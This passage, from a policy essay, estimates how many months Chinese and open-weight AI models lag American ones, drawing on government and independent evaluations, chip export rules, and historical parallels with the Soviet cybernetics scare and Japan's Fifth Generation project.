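CAISI uses a statistical fit to find the model abilities and task difficulties that best match all the scores. It then converts the abilities to a scale on which each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 per cent of the time on a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time. The closest match for DeepSeek V4 Pro was GPT-5, released about eight months earlier. On the benchmarks DeepSeek itself chose, the lag had appeared to be about two months.

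The model did best on familiar public tests. It scored 97 per cent on a set of competition mathematics problems, against 100 for GPT-5.5. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which models rewrite programs in a different programming language, it scored 44 per cent, against 78 for GPT-5.5. GLM-5.2 had the same weakness two months later. Z.ai placed it between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but it scored 42 per cent on PortBench, against 61 for Opus 4.8.

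AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, tested models on cyber attacks. Each model had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, from beginner to expert level, and ten attempts at breaking into a simulated company network of about 20 computers. Breaking all the way in requires 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched the best models from four months earlier. On the network, it got as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older.

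AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer network simulations than short tasks, and because a model may stall either from a lack of hacking skill or from losing track of a long task. The simulated networks have no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

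Two other evaluators broadly agree about GLM-5.2. CAISI also judged its cyber capability comparable to that of Claude Opus 4.6. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* places it in a similar range to Opus 4.6 and two other American models but finds it less reliable, because it often began long attacks well but failed to complete them.

Kimi K3 did better in the joint British and American test a few weeks later. On average it reached step 17 of the 32 on the simulated network, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. The institutes also asked models to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. The strongest American models took full control in 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 never did.

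Epoch AI instead measured the lag for open models as a group. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model and found the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better. It compared models on an index that combines many benchmarks, and allowed for error by recalculating the index many times from random resamples of the scores. An open model counted as having caught up if it scored higher than the leading model in at least 5 per cent of these recalculations. This generous rule gave an average lag of four months. The lag was six months when Epoch required the open model to have the higher estimated score.

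| Evaluator and date | Comparison | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, all subjects | about 8 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, all subjects | about 6 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, cyber | about 4 |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, cyber | 4 to 7 |
| AISI, July 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, short cyber tasks | 5 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open model against best closed model | 4 to 6 |
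| Epoch AI, from 2023 | Best Chinese model against best American model | 7 on average, from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, cyber | 6 to 7 |

The gap between open and closed models only roughly matches the gap between China and the United States. The leading open models of 2026 were mostly Chinese, but OpenAI has also published open weights, and Alibaba keeps some of its models closed.

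### Why the estimates disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. Developers can tune their models to public benchmarks, and Epoch suspects that open-weight developers do so more aggressively than others. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared public benchmarks with private ones and found that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The post also notes that private tests may overstate the gap, because the people who run them often use Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and a company that runs a model badly will make it look weaker. CAISI avoided this problem with DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 by running the models itself.

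The gap between American and Chinese models can also look small as a percentage when the lag is several months. Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 concluded that the gap had "effectively closed". Business Today (2026) reported that the leading American model was 2.7 per cent ahead in March. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3 per cent in October and called it the lowest on record. These percentages depend on how the scale is set. On Epoch's index, Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 and GPT-5.5 scored 158.2, a difference of about 4 per cent. Adding 1,000 to every score would not change what the index measures, but it would shrink the difference to 0.6 per cent. A lag in months would stay the same, although it depends on how fast the leader is moving.

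It is harder to say whether the gap is growing. AISI found that open models had been 6 to 10 months behind in cyber tasks through most of 2025, so the lag of 4 to 7 months was an improvement. Epoch's general measure for open models went slightly the other way, from three months to four. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* contrasts CAISI's graph, in which the American lead widens, with an index from the company Artificial Analysis, in which it stays roughly constant. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, thought the lag might reach nine months as export controls and a crackdown on distillation took effect. (Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.)

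The Decoder adds that CAISI probably has a political agenda. The suspicion is reasonable, since NIST, its parent agency, describes CAISI as a key part of the effort to secure American leadership in AI. The US Air Force had a similar interest in its missile estimates. But outsiders can check much of CAISI's work by downloading the same models and running the public benchmarks. They cannot check the results from PortBench, which produced some of the largest gaps, because CAISI keeps its questions secret to prevent developers from training on them. AISI's agreement with CAISI on GLM-5.2 is therefore valuable, though it covers only cyber tasks and comes from a close ally.

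Even so, the published estimates for 2026 mostly fall between four and nine months. Analysts judging a published AI model work under much better conditions than those who estimated Soviet missile strength in 1960.

### What stays out of sight

All these lags compare release dates, and a laboratory may finish a model long before it releases it. If the leader holds its models back for longer than the follower does, then

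true lag = measured lag + leader's delay − follower's delay.

If a follower releases its model four months after the leader, but the leader held its own finished model for five months and the follower for only one, the real gap between them is eight months. If those holding times are reversed, there is no gap. Epoch warns that its figure may be too low because leading closed laboratories do not always release their most capable models, for safety, business or competitive reasons. Chinese developers also hold models back. Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks in August 2026 to test and strengthen its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

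Classified work is harder to detect. A military laboratory can download a public model, adapt it in secret and publish nothing. Outsiders would know which model it started from but not what it made. Such a programme would almost never appear in papers or benchmarks, so its absence there is hardly any evidence that it does not exist. A large secret training run might show up in purchases of chips or electricity, but a small team adapting a published model would need little of either. This may be why *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (Axios, 2026) calls China's progress one of the biggest unknowns in AI security, even though so many of its models are open to inspection.

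Access is also unequal, because CAISI can run and inspect a Chinese open-weight model on its own servers, while a Chinese evaluator can usually reach the leading American models only through their developers. For its capability tests, CAISI used versions of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with some safeguards switched off. The public versions refuse more requests, so a foreign tester relying on them would probably underestimate what American models can do in a cyber attack.

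Testing also provides some information about safety, though less than about capability. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber requests, but it refused none of the ten tasks in which CAISI asked it to build working exploits without stating a malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, but less often than the other Chinese models. These results show how the model behaves, but not what checks Z.ai made during development, how well it guards its unreleased models, or what would persuade it to stop a dangerous project.

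This gap in knowledge matters for the race models because a benchmark does not quite measure capability as the models define it. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a team's performance is its capability minus the safety it has chosen, c − s. A team with a capability of 1.0 that takes considerable care (s = 0.5) and a team with a capability of 0.6 that takes almost none (s = 0.1) would both perform at 0.5 and look the same in a test. Under private information, a team chooses s = c/(1 + e), where e is enmity, so its performance is c·e/(1 + e). An observer who knew e could calculate c from the team's performance, but no benchmark measures enmity.

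### Capability and aims

A shared path thus helps a state judge how strong its rival's published models are, but much less whether to trust that rival. Tests of GLM-5.2 show that it can write exploits, but not whether anyone in Beijing plans to use them. Chinese tests of an American model would reveal just as little about Washington's plans. Before 1914, Britain had the same difficulty judging what Germany intended to do with its fleet.

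A state's willingness to let its companies publish their models may reveal something about its aims. A state that hoped to win through a secret lead would have reason to stop its companies from releasing their best models to everyone, including its rival. China allowed Z.ai and Moonshot to release theirs until at least the summer of 2026. Inferring aims from publication faintly resembles Jervis's hope that peaceful states could recognise one another by their choice of weapons.

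Published weights are weak evidence, however, because companies release them to win users and reputation, and a government may allow this while keeping other work secret. The government may also change its mind. A rival would notice if the weights stopped coming, but would not know whether the reason was safety, profit or a military programme. To find out, it would need spies or an agreement that let it check.

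## What separate development hides

American and Chinese AI developers still have much in common, but governments and companies are reducing the overlap. Americans have twice before been alarmed by a foreign computing programme that followed a different path from their own, once in the Soviet Union and once in Japan. Both countries had announced their plans publicly, but Americans struggled to distinguish those plans from what existed.

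### The cybernetics scare

In 1948 the American mathematician Norbert Wiener used the word "cybernetics" for the study of control and communication in animals and machines. The Soviet press attacked it in the early 1950s as a pseudo-science. After Stalin's death, Soviet scientists adopted the word and extended it to computing, economics, linguistics and genetics, which had fared badly under Stalin. Baltic Worlds' *The Cybernetics Scare and the Origins of the Internet* (2009) describes their most ambitious plan, in which regional computer centres would collect economic data and a national network would join them into a single system for running the economy. In 1961 the Communist Party added cybernetics to its programme.

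Gerovitch (2008), a historian of Soviet computing, writes that the CIA set up a special branch to study the danger from Soviet cybernetics. On 15 October 1962 John Ford, who led the CIA's work on the subject, was speaking to Attorney General Robert Kennedy and other senior officials about the Soviet commitment to cybernetics when news of Soviet missiles in Cuba interrupted him. Five days later, during the missile crisis, the presidential adviser Arthur Schlesinger wrote to Robert Kennedy that by 1970 self-teaching computers might be managing whole Soviet industries. He concluded that "we are finished" if the Americans went on neglecting cybernetics.

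The actual project was modest. The Moscow institute that was supposed to develop the system opened in 1963 with a few crowded rooms and no computer. In February 1964 the CIA reported that architects and engineers were drawing up plans for the system's headquarters, but the institute did not get a building until the mid-1970s. In 1967 it got its first computer, which was slow and unreliable, and installed it in a local school. Its first network had two machines. Officials whose power depended on the existing planning system obstructed the reform, and the Ministry of Defence, which was building its own network, refused to share it.

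Part of the American mistake came from the word "cybernetics". Ford complained that the Soviet bloc had a programme in cybernetics and the United States had none. But Americans were doing much of the same work under other names, such as operations research, the use of mathematics to plan complicated activities. The economist Kenneth Arrow made this point in a letter of 1 November 1962, in which he said he thought Soviet work on mathematical planning amounted to no more than American companies were already doing between them. The two countries divided up the subject differently, so comparing programmes called "cybernetics" was bound to make the Soviet one look enormous.

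The analysts also measured activity rather than results. The CIA's *Major Developments in the Sovbloc Cybernetics Programs in 1965* (1966) counts new institutes, journals and conferences, and reports that the number of cybernetics institutes roughly doubled during 1965. But by its own account, the new institutes at Yerevan and Baku were reorganised from existing computer centres. The analysts had also newly identified more than 100 computer centres, and thought some might become part of the national network. According to Baltic Worlds, such centres rarely had more than one machine, and none was linked to a network.

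Baltic Worlds concludes that the CIA wildly overestimated the threat. This is a little hard on the 1966 report, in which the CIA described the network as "still at an early stage" and expected it to be some years before the best new Soviet computer led to widely available machines. The analysts judged the existing technology fairly well. They were much worse at judging whether the Soviet government would carry out what its scientists proposed, and they seem to have mistaken the scientists' enthusiasm for policy. They had plenty to read about the programme, but most of it came from people trying to persuade their own government to adopt it.

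President Kennedy asked his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, to find out how the two countries compared. Wiesner assembled a panel of leading experts, which met several times in 1963. Herbert Simon, an AI pioneer who took part in its work, recalled that it dismissed the CIA's account as a fairy story. Wiesner visited the Soviet Union the following year, and the only modern automated factory he could find was a champagne bottling plant. The CIA kept issuing reports on the subject for at least two more years.

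Simon joked that the panel had been too honest. If it had called the Soviet project dangerous, he wrote, American AI research would have had all the money it could use for years. The US defence department began to fund AI generously in 1963 anyway. The timing suggests the scare may have helped, but J. C. R. Licklider, the official in charge of the money, had already published his ideas about computing in 1960. Baltic Worlds also notes that the scare made the word "cybernetics" politically suspect in the United States, so it became harder to get federal money for anything with that name.

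### Japan's open project

In 1981 Japan announced a plan for a "fifth generation" of computers that would reason from stored knowledge. The machines would run many processors in parallel and use logic programming, in which the programmer writes facts and rules and the computer works out what follows from them. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) gives the cost as ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million, between 1982 and 1992. The project employed around 100 young engineers.

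The Japanese did all of this openly. The project's research centre, ICOT, held conferences, published a journal in English and hosted foreign researchers. The American government helped pay for such visits, and a scientist who spent a year in Japan on the first of these grants wrote the *ICOT Evaluation Report* (1992). The methods themselves came from abroad, since researchers in Marseille and London had invented logic programming.

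Even so, the plan caused alarm. Gaines recalls in *Perspectives on Fifth Generation Computing* that it came as a shock and Western researchers quickly changed direction to match it. In the United States, the loudest warning came from the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck, who argued in a 1983 book that Japan was about to dominate AI, an American invention. Roland and Shiman report in *Strategic Computing* (2002) that other computer scientists derided Feigenbaum but Congress believed him. A senior aide to the House Armed Services Committee complained that the government seemed indifferent to the Japanese threat.

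Feigenbaum had been to Japan to see the project. Robert Cooper, the head of the defence department's research agency, DARPA, and Robert Kahn, who ran its computing office, had also gone, and came home convinced that the Japanese were far behind the United States and heading down the wrong path. All three were well informed and had access to the same project, yet Feigenbaum reached the opposite conclusion, so secrecy cannot explain the alarm.

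Japan frightened Congress because its companies had already beaten American ones at making cars and televisions and were gaining in computer chips. The congressional aide told Cooper to look at what the Japanese had done to the car industry and expect the same in computers. The unfamiliarity of logic programming does not explain the fear by itself, since the method came from France and Britain, and they do not seem to have frightened Congress. It did play a more limited part, because members of Congress could not judge for themselves whether a logic machine would work. They had to choose which expert to believe, and Japan's record in other industries made the frightening one more convincing.

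Cooper might have calmed them, but he wanted money for the Strategic Computing Initiative, a plan to build intelligent machines, so he used their fear instead. "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies," he later admitted to Roland and Shiman, who think the Japanese threat did more than anything else to sell the programme in Congress. Cooper said he had even gone to Japan to gather material for this argument. The executive summary of the published plan, DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983), justifies the programme by recent technical advances and the needs of the armed forces, and does not mention Japan. Wiesner's experts had a similar chance twenty years earlier, but declined to profit from a foreign threat they did not believe in.

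The American programme was more military than the Japanese programme it was meant to answer. Japan's industry ministry wanted better computers for business and society, while DARPA proposed a vehicle that could drive itself across a battlefield, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help naval commanders manage a battle. Cooper insisted on these uses because he thought generals and admirals would never support a programme that offered them only faster chips, not because DARPA had misread Japan's aims. Frederick Brooks and Robert Everett, two eminent engineers on a Pentagon advisory panel, doubted that AI was ready for such uses. Brooks feared that the programme would waste a generation of the best young scientists on problems nobody could yet solve. The panel reported in December 1984, a year after President Reagan had signed the programme into law.

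Neither country built the thinking machines it wanted. According to Roland and Shiman, DARPA spent an extra $1 billion over ten years, more than twice the cost of the Japanese project. It achieved some notable technical successes but not machine intelligence, and then renamed the effort and gave it a more modest goal. Japan's industry ministry admitted failure in 1992. Tech Monitor reported that most of the companies involved had built only single prototypes. Some specialists judged the project more favourably. Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, praised the gains from parallel computing and the use of logic to design hardware and software together. A *New York Times* article reproduced by Watkins listed the training of hundreds or perhaps thousands of engineers as a benefit.

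Within a few years American opinion had reversed. In 1993 the Japanese researcher Hiroaki Kitano won a major AI prize for work that included parallel computing. Hendler (1994) reports that this astonished many American researchers, who had dismissed Japanese work in the field along with the Fifth Generation project. He thought they were surprised because they didn't know what the Japanese were doing. By then, a panel of experts sponsored by the American government had visited 19 Japanese sites and published its findings, so the information was available to anyone who looked for it (Feigenbaum, 1993, *Knowledge-based systems in Japan*).

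### Chips, rented and home-made

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. This gives Chinese companies a strong reason to develop their own, and Huawei designs both AI processors and the software that runs on them. But Chinese companies have also been able to use American chips by renting time on them in other countries.

A rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs American export controls, is meant to stop this. It came into force on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will provide a large amount of computing to a company that is based in, or has a parent company in, China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.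 The rule also covers customers who train models on behalf of such companies, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", the measure of chip speed in American export law. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a calculation that this equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. With the same peak speed and utilisation as in the earlier example of a training run, these chips provide

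750 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second.

At that rate, training a model on the scale of GPT-4 (2.1 × 10²⁵ operations) would take more than two years. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which Epoch AI estimates used about 5.6 × 10²⁴ operations, would take seven months. A Chinese developer can therefore do useful work below the threshold, but will struggle to keep up with the leaders unless it finds chips elsewhere.

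Moving training to China makes it harder for outsiders to follow. They can estimate the size of a training run if they know how many chips it used, how fast the chips are and how long they ran. When a Chinese company rents Nvidia chips in Malaysia, the data centre's owner knows how many it is using and for how long, and the chips' speed is public. When the company trains on Huawei chips at home, an American analyst may know none of these things.

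The rule also creates new information about the American chips that stay within reach. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that suppliers must keep records of how data centres check their customers, including who ultimately owns them. If a data centre withholds these details, the supplier must assume the worst. The rule covers chips already installed, so the owner of a foreign data centre may need permission to take on a large Chinese customer later. Suppliers need licences for most advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. American companies that receive chips there are exempt but must report every month, according to Katten. Malaysia plans to make its data centres disclose their imports of such chips and their power use.

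These records are less useful the more chips are missing from them. With the invented error factors used earlier, the likely range for a training run was 1.4 to 3.0 × 10²⁵ operations for familiar chips and 0.9 to 4.9 × 10²⁵ for unfamiliar ones, if the analyst roughly knew how many there were. If a company used smuggled Nvidia chips, the analyst would know their speed, but the true number could be three times the estimate or a third of it. The range would then be 0.7 to 6.6 × 10²⁵. With these factors, losing count of familiar chips widens the range more than switching to unfamiliar ones. An analyst can also eventually buy a Huawei chip and measure its speed, but there are no published sales figures for smuggled chips. American estimates may therefore become less accurate if the rule drives Chinese buyers to the black market than if it drives them to Huawei.

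Legal sales, by contrast, give American officials a fairly good idea of how many chips went to China and who bought them. Under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026), the bureau considers applications to sell some chips to China, including the H200, case by case. It had previously presumed that it would refuse them. The policy limits shipments of each product to China and Macau to half the volume that goes to customers in the United States. It also requires buyers to screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

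Training on different chips hides much less about the finished model, because outsiders can run published weights on other hardware. If Z.ai had trained GLM-5.2 entirely on Chinese chips, CAISI could still have run the same tests, although it might have had a little more trouble getting the model to perform at its best.

### Closed models and copying

Chinese testers still depend on American developers for access to the leading American models. A company can refuse them an account, slow down heavy use or block whole subjects such as cyber attacks. If it offers its models' strongest abilities only to approved customers, it cuts off this access almost completely.

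Most of these limits come from the companies. The American government included an export control on the weights of the most advanced closed models in its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, but it never enforced that rule. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the rule of November 2026 formally removed the control on weights. Washington has meanwhile tightened its controls on chips.

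Chinese analysts can still learn about American models from CAISI, an American agency whose reports on Chinese models also give scores for American ones, including some versions with safeguards switched off. Chinese laboratories could not easily produce these scores themselves, so the analysts have to trust the agency's results.

Disputes over distillation have given the companies another reason to restrict access. American developers accuse Chinese ones of training on American models' answers. A developer can make this harder by closing suspicious accounts and hiding the reasoning behind a model's answers. These defences also hinder foreign researchers who only want to know how good the model is. Without the reasoning, researchers cannot tell whether the model solved a problem by a sound method or a lucky guess.

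The accusation of copying also affects how Americans judge Chinese models. If a Chinese developer copied an American model, a high test score mainly reflects how well the developer can follow, and it should fall behind once the copying stops. If the developer found its own methods, the score is a better guide to what it will do next. The benchmark result looks the same in both cases. An American official who thinks everything is copied will expect too much from a crackdown, and could then be surprised, much as American researchers were when Kitano won his prize. Successful copying also keeps the two countries' models similar, because a model trained on another's answers tends to resemble it. A crackdown that worked would push Chinese developers towards methods that Americans know less well.

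Company secrecy also hides information from rivals. When developers stop describing their methods, training compute becomes harder to estimate. Epoch AI's figure for GPT-5, for example, is speculative. Outsiders cannot test models that a company keeps for its own use, and those models can speed up work on the next one if researchers use them to write code and run experiments. The published lag would then reflect neither how far ahead the leader is nor how fast it is advancing. Purchases of chips and electricity would still give rivals some idea of the scale of the work.

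### The price of a lead

These are reasons to expect outsiders' estimates to get worse, but they do not show that this has happened. The published estimates of the Chinese lag in 2026 mostly agree to within a few months, but they concern models that anyone can test. Nobody can check an estimate of a secret programme until the secrets come out. The rule on rented chips is also very new, and it gives data centres that already serve Chinese companies 90 days to obtain a licence. If the estimates do get worse, the first signs would probably be wider disagreement among evaluators about the same developer, or capable models that none of them expected.

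Supporters of export controls answer that the controls are meant to keep China from catching up, and that a clear lead may do more for American safety than knowledge of China's programme. In the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader that can see it is far ahead takes more care. Controls that widen the gap could therefore make the leader safer, even if it learns less about its rival.

The argument works only if the leader believes in its lead. In that model, with enmity at 1, a leader that knows the gap chooses a safety level equal to it. Suppose controls double the gap from 0.2 to 0.4 but leave the leader with a margin of error of 0.3 in either direction. A leader that plans for the worst case will act as if the gap were 0.1, so its safety falls from 0.2 to 0.1 even though its lead has doubled. If the margin were only 0.1, it would act as if the gap were 0.3 and raise its safety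 to 0.3. For a leader of this kind, controls improve safety only when they add more to the gap than to the margin of error. A leader that acts on its best estimate would raise its safety to 0.4.

Controls also leave many connections in place. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) points out that officials will review licence applications for foreign data centres case by case, so the rule is not a complete ban. The rule exempts systems that recommend products and posts to customers, and it seems to allow a Chinese company to rent a smaller amount of computing at each of several unconnected sites. Researchers in both countries read each other's papers. Above all, Chinese developers have kept publishing their models' weights, and an American tester can learn more from a published model than from a complete list of the chips used to train it.

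During the cybernetics scare, the CIA had manifestos and lists of institutes but no Soviet system that it could run. The main difference now is that benchmarks give the United States and China a common measure of AI systems, whatever a laboratory calls its work and whichever chips it uses. But benchmarks cover only the tasks their designers included, and most of those that Washington relies on come from Western organisations. If Chinese developers turned to uses that those tests do not cover, such as running factories, American analysts might again have to judge a programme from its announcements.

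## What Washington and Beijing believe about each other

Senior American officials sound sure that China is behind in AI. In clips played by Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026), President Trump says America leads "by a lot", Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says China is "trailing substantially", and Interior Secretary Doug Burgum says the United States "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race". Published tests confirm the American lead, though most put it at months. Many specialists on China disagree with the politicians about what China wants AI for, which the tests don't measure.

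### Whether Beijing wants AGI

According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, American fear of losing an AI race to China dates from 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. But a country can lead in AI without trying to build AGI. The AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive national strategy for AI, mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence. It aims to spread AI through the country's industries, mainly to strengthen the economy and cope with demographic problems. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 promises to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", but Transformer considers this wording too cautious to commit Beijing to any particular approach.

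In the *People's Daily*, China's top economic planning body compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. A government that sees AI as something like electricity will want it in every factory, and has less reason to panic if another country gets it first. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, describes the Chinese as "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled", meaning they take AI very seriously but mostly want to use it in manufacturing, health care, drug research and government. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, is more cautious. It finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but does not guide Chinese developers as it guides Silicon Valley, and may never do so.

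Translation adds to the confusion. The Chinese term translated as "AGI" is closer to "general-purpose artificial intelligence" and suggests wide use more than superhuman ability. During the cybernetics scare, Americans misjudged Soviet work partly because "cybernetics" covered different work in the two countries. Readers who see "AGI" in a translated Chinese plan could likewise be wrong to assume that it means what Silicon Valley means by it, or that it never does.

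Official documents would not reveal a secret aim, so China's conduct is better evidence. According to Transformer, a serious state programme to build AGI would require centralised computing power, and Beijing has made no concerted effort to centralise it. The Chinese developer Zhipu, now Z.ai, raised about $2 billion from investors and its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone put $13 billion into OpenAI. An article in Foreign Affairs estimates that American firms control roughly 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power and Chinese firms around 10 per cent.

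These figures reflect both what China wants and what it can get. Export controls limit its supply of chips, and a country that badly wanted AGI but lacked chips would also concentrate on cheap models and wide adoption. Beijing's behaviour when the limits loosen is more revealing. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, writes that after Washington allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 chip, the Chinese government made its companies seek approval before buying any. Remarks by the American Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, suggested that none had been sold by then. A government in a hurry to build AGI would presumably have taken the chips, whereas one that expected a long contest might accept some delay to protect its own chip industry. The approval requirement is therefore evidence that Beijing is not rushing to build AGI, but it is not evidence that Beijing doesn't want to build it.

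The heads of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba have all said that they want to build AGI, but Chinese scientists disagree about how to do it. Zhu Songchun, who leads a state-backed institute for general AI in Beijing, doubts that ever larger language models will lead to AGI. He and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, argue that a true AGI must be able to act in the physical world. If a large Chinese programme followed their advice, American analysts who watch data centres and language benchmarks might miss much of it.

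China's leaders may not know what their country's own companies are about to produce. Graylin says neither government knew much about DeepSeek's innovations before the company became famous in January 2025. He adds that Beijing can still direct companies when it thinks critical national interests are at stake. The public evidence suggests that China's leaders mainly want adoption, that some of its companies want AGI, and that the leaders could back those companies if they changed their minds.

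### Why many Americans think the race is real

That last possibility worries people who believe in the race. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that the Chinese Communist Party would wake up to AGI, and wrote that "the free world's very survival is at stake". If he is right, the AI+ Initiative is a poor guide to what Beijing will be doing in two years, and Washington should not wait for proof. But hardly any Chinese document or decision could count against this argument, because those who accept it can take a cautious plan as a sign that the party has not woken up yet.

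Others think the race comes from a political conflict that even perfect information about China's laboratories would not lessen. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP, 2026), which also defends the Team B exercise, argues that the United States and China want different world orders and that AI is a means to the power to shape them. In *The Tech High Ground*, Sullivan (2026) calls technology "the central front" in the competition, which he helped to run as President Biden's national security adviser.

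The danger of losing an AI race depends on whether the winner would gain a decisive strategic advantage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in 2014 for a lead large enough to allow "complete world domination". Transformer reports that the idea became popular in Washington after ChatGPT's release in 2022, along with the beliefs that AGI was close and would arrive suddenly.

Graylin, who thinks that AI has no finish line, notes that America's nuclear monopoly lasted only four years. Mateusz, in a post written at the research group Convergence Analysis, adds that the United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq and still failed to get what it wanted. These are good reasons to doubt that AGI would bring permanent dominance, but they are less reassuring about the years just after one side gets it. Believers in the race often expect AI to take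 over AI research and improve itself rapidly, in which case four years would be a very long time to hold a lead.

Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official, agrees that the two countries compete but rejects the idea of a single sprint. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre count at least five races, including those to bring AI into national security organisations, spread it through the economy and shape the technology that other countries use. In January 2026 Kahl called the AI race a myth in an article for *Foreign Affairs*. His main evidence, as summarised in ThinkTankWeekly's *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), is that the two powers are not converging on the same technological or strategic path.

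An analyst quoted in The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* argues that once models are good enough, the advantage goes to whoever puts them to use fastest, and that a three-month lead in models can quickly disappear. Chan thinks China's interest in adoption shows that it isn't in the same race as the United States, but that interest is alarming to someone who expects adoption to win wars.

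### Who promotes the race

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a British-based researcher on AI risk, calls the idea of a race to decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction" that could become self-fulfilling. Transformer's history of the idea draws on a paper that the history's author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh and others. According to the history, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars of public money to keep up. An official later concluded that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch".

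Military suppliers had similar reasons to stress the threat. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a congressional subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. His company won a $249 million defence deal in 2022. In 2021, a national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, warned about China and recommended a fivefold increase in Pentagon spending on AI. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024.

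This shows that people profited from the story, but the threat could still be real. It is more telling that American officials have used the same rival to justify opposite policies. The Biden administration cited the race when it cut off China's access to advanced chips. President Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, cited it as a reason to spread American technology as widely as possible. Companies took positions that suited them. Nvidia, which sells the chips, called the controls "misguided", while Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, wanted them tightened.

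The Biden and Trump administrations also disagreed about how fast AI will develop, which explains a good part of their disagreement over China. Senior people around Biden took the prospect of AGI seriously, while Sriram Krishnan, an adviser to Trump, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". It makes sense to deny a rival chips if AGI is close, whereas if it is far off, Washington may prefer to sell them and keep customers dependent on American hardware.

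The critics have connections too. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, a foundation focused on global catastrophic risks, which has close links with Anthropic and funded RAND when it was called Open Philanthropy. Graylin spent 35 years helping American companies build technology businesses in China. R. David Edelman, who worked on technology policy under President Obama, thinks the race is less of an American invention than the critics suggest. He told Brookings that it is largely "a rationalization of policy" in the United States but a real political and economic imperative in China.

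### How America looks from Beijing

Chinese analysts can read about American ambitions in published documents. The first line of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 announces a race for global dominance in AI. AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* calls "breakaway tech dominance" the often unstated default ambition of many leaders in the competition. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed in 2024 that a coalition of democracies build AI quickly while denying chips to its rivals. As Transformer describes the plan, authoritarian countries could then accept liberal democracy in return for a share of the benefits, or face a superior army. A reader in Beijing could reasonably conclude that a leading American laboratory hoped to help change China's system of government.

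It is hard for Chinese analysts to tell which Americans speak for the government. In the 1960s the CIA mistook the enthusiasm of Soviet cyberneticians for state policy, and Chinese analysts could easily make the same mistake about Silicon Valley. American companies are spending enormous sums to reach AGI, while a White House adviser dismisses the idea that it is near. Analysts whose job is to look for threats will probably quote the companies rather than the adviser.

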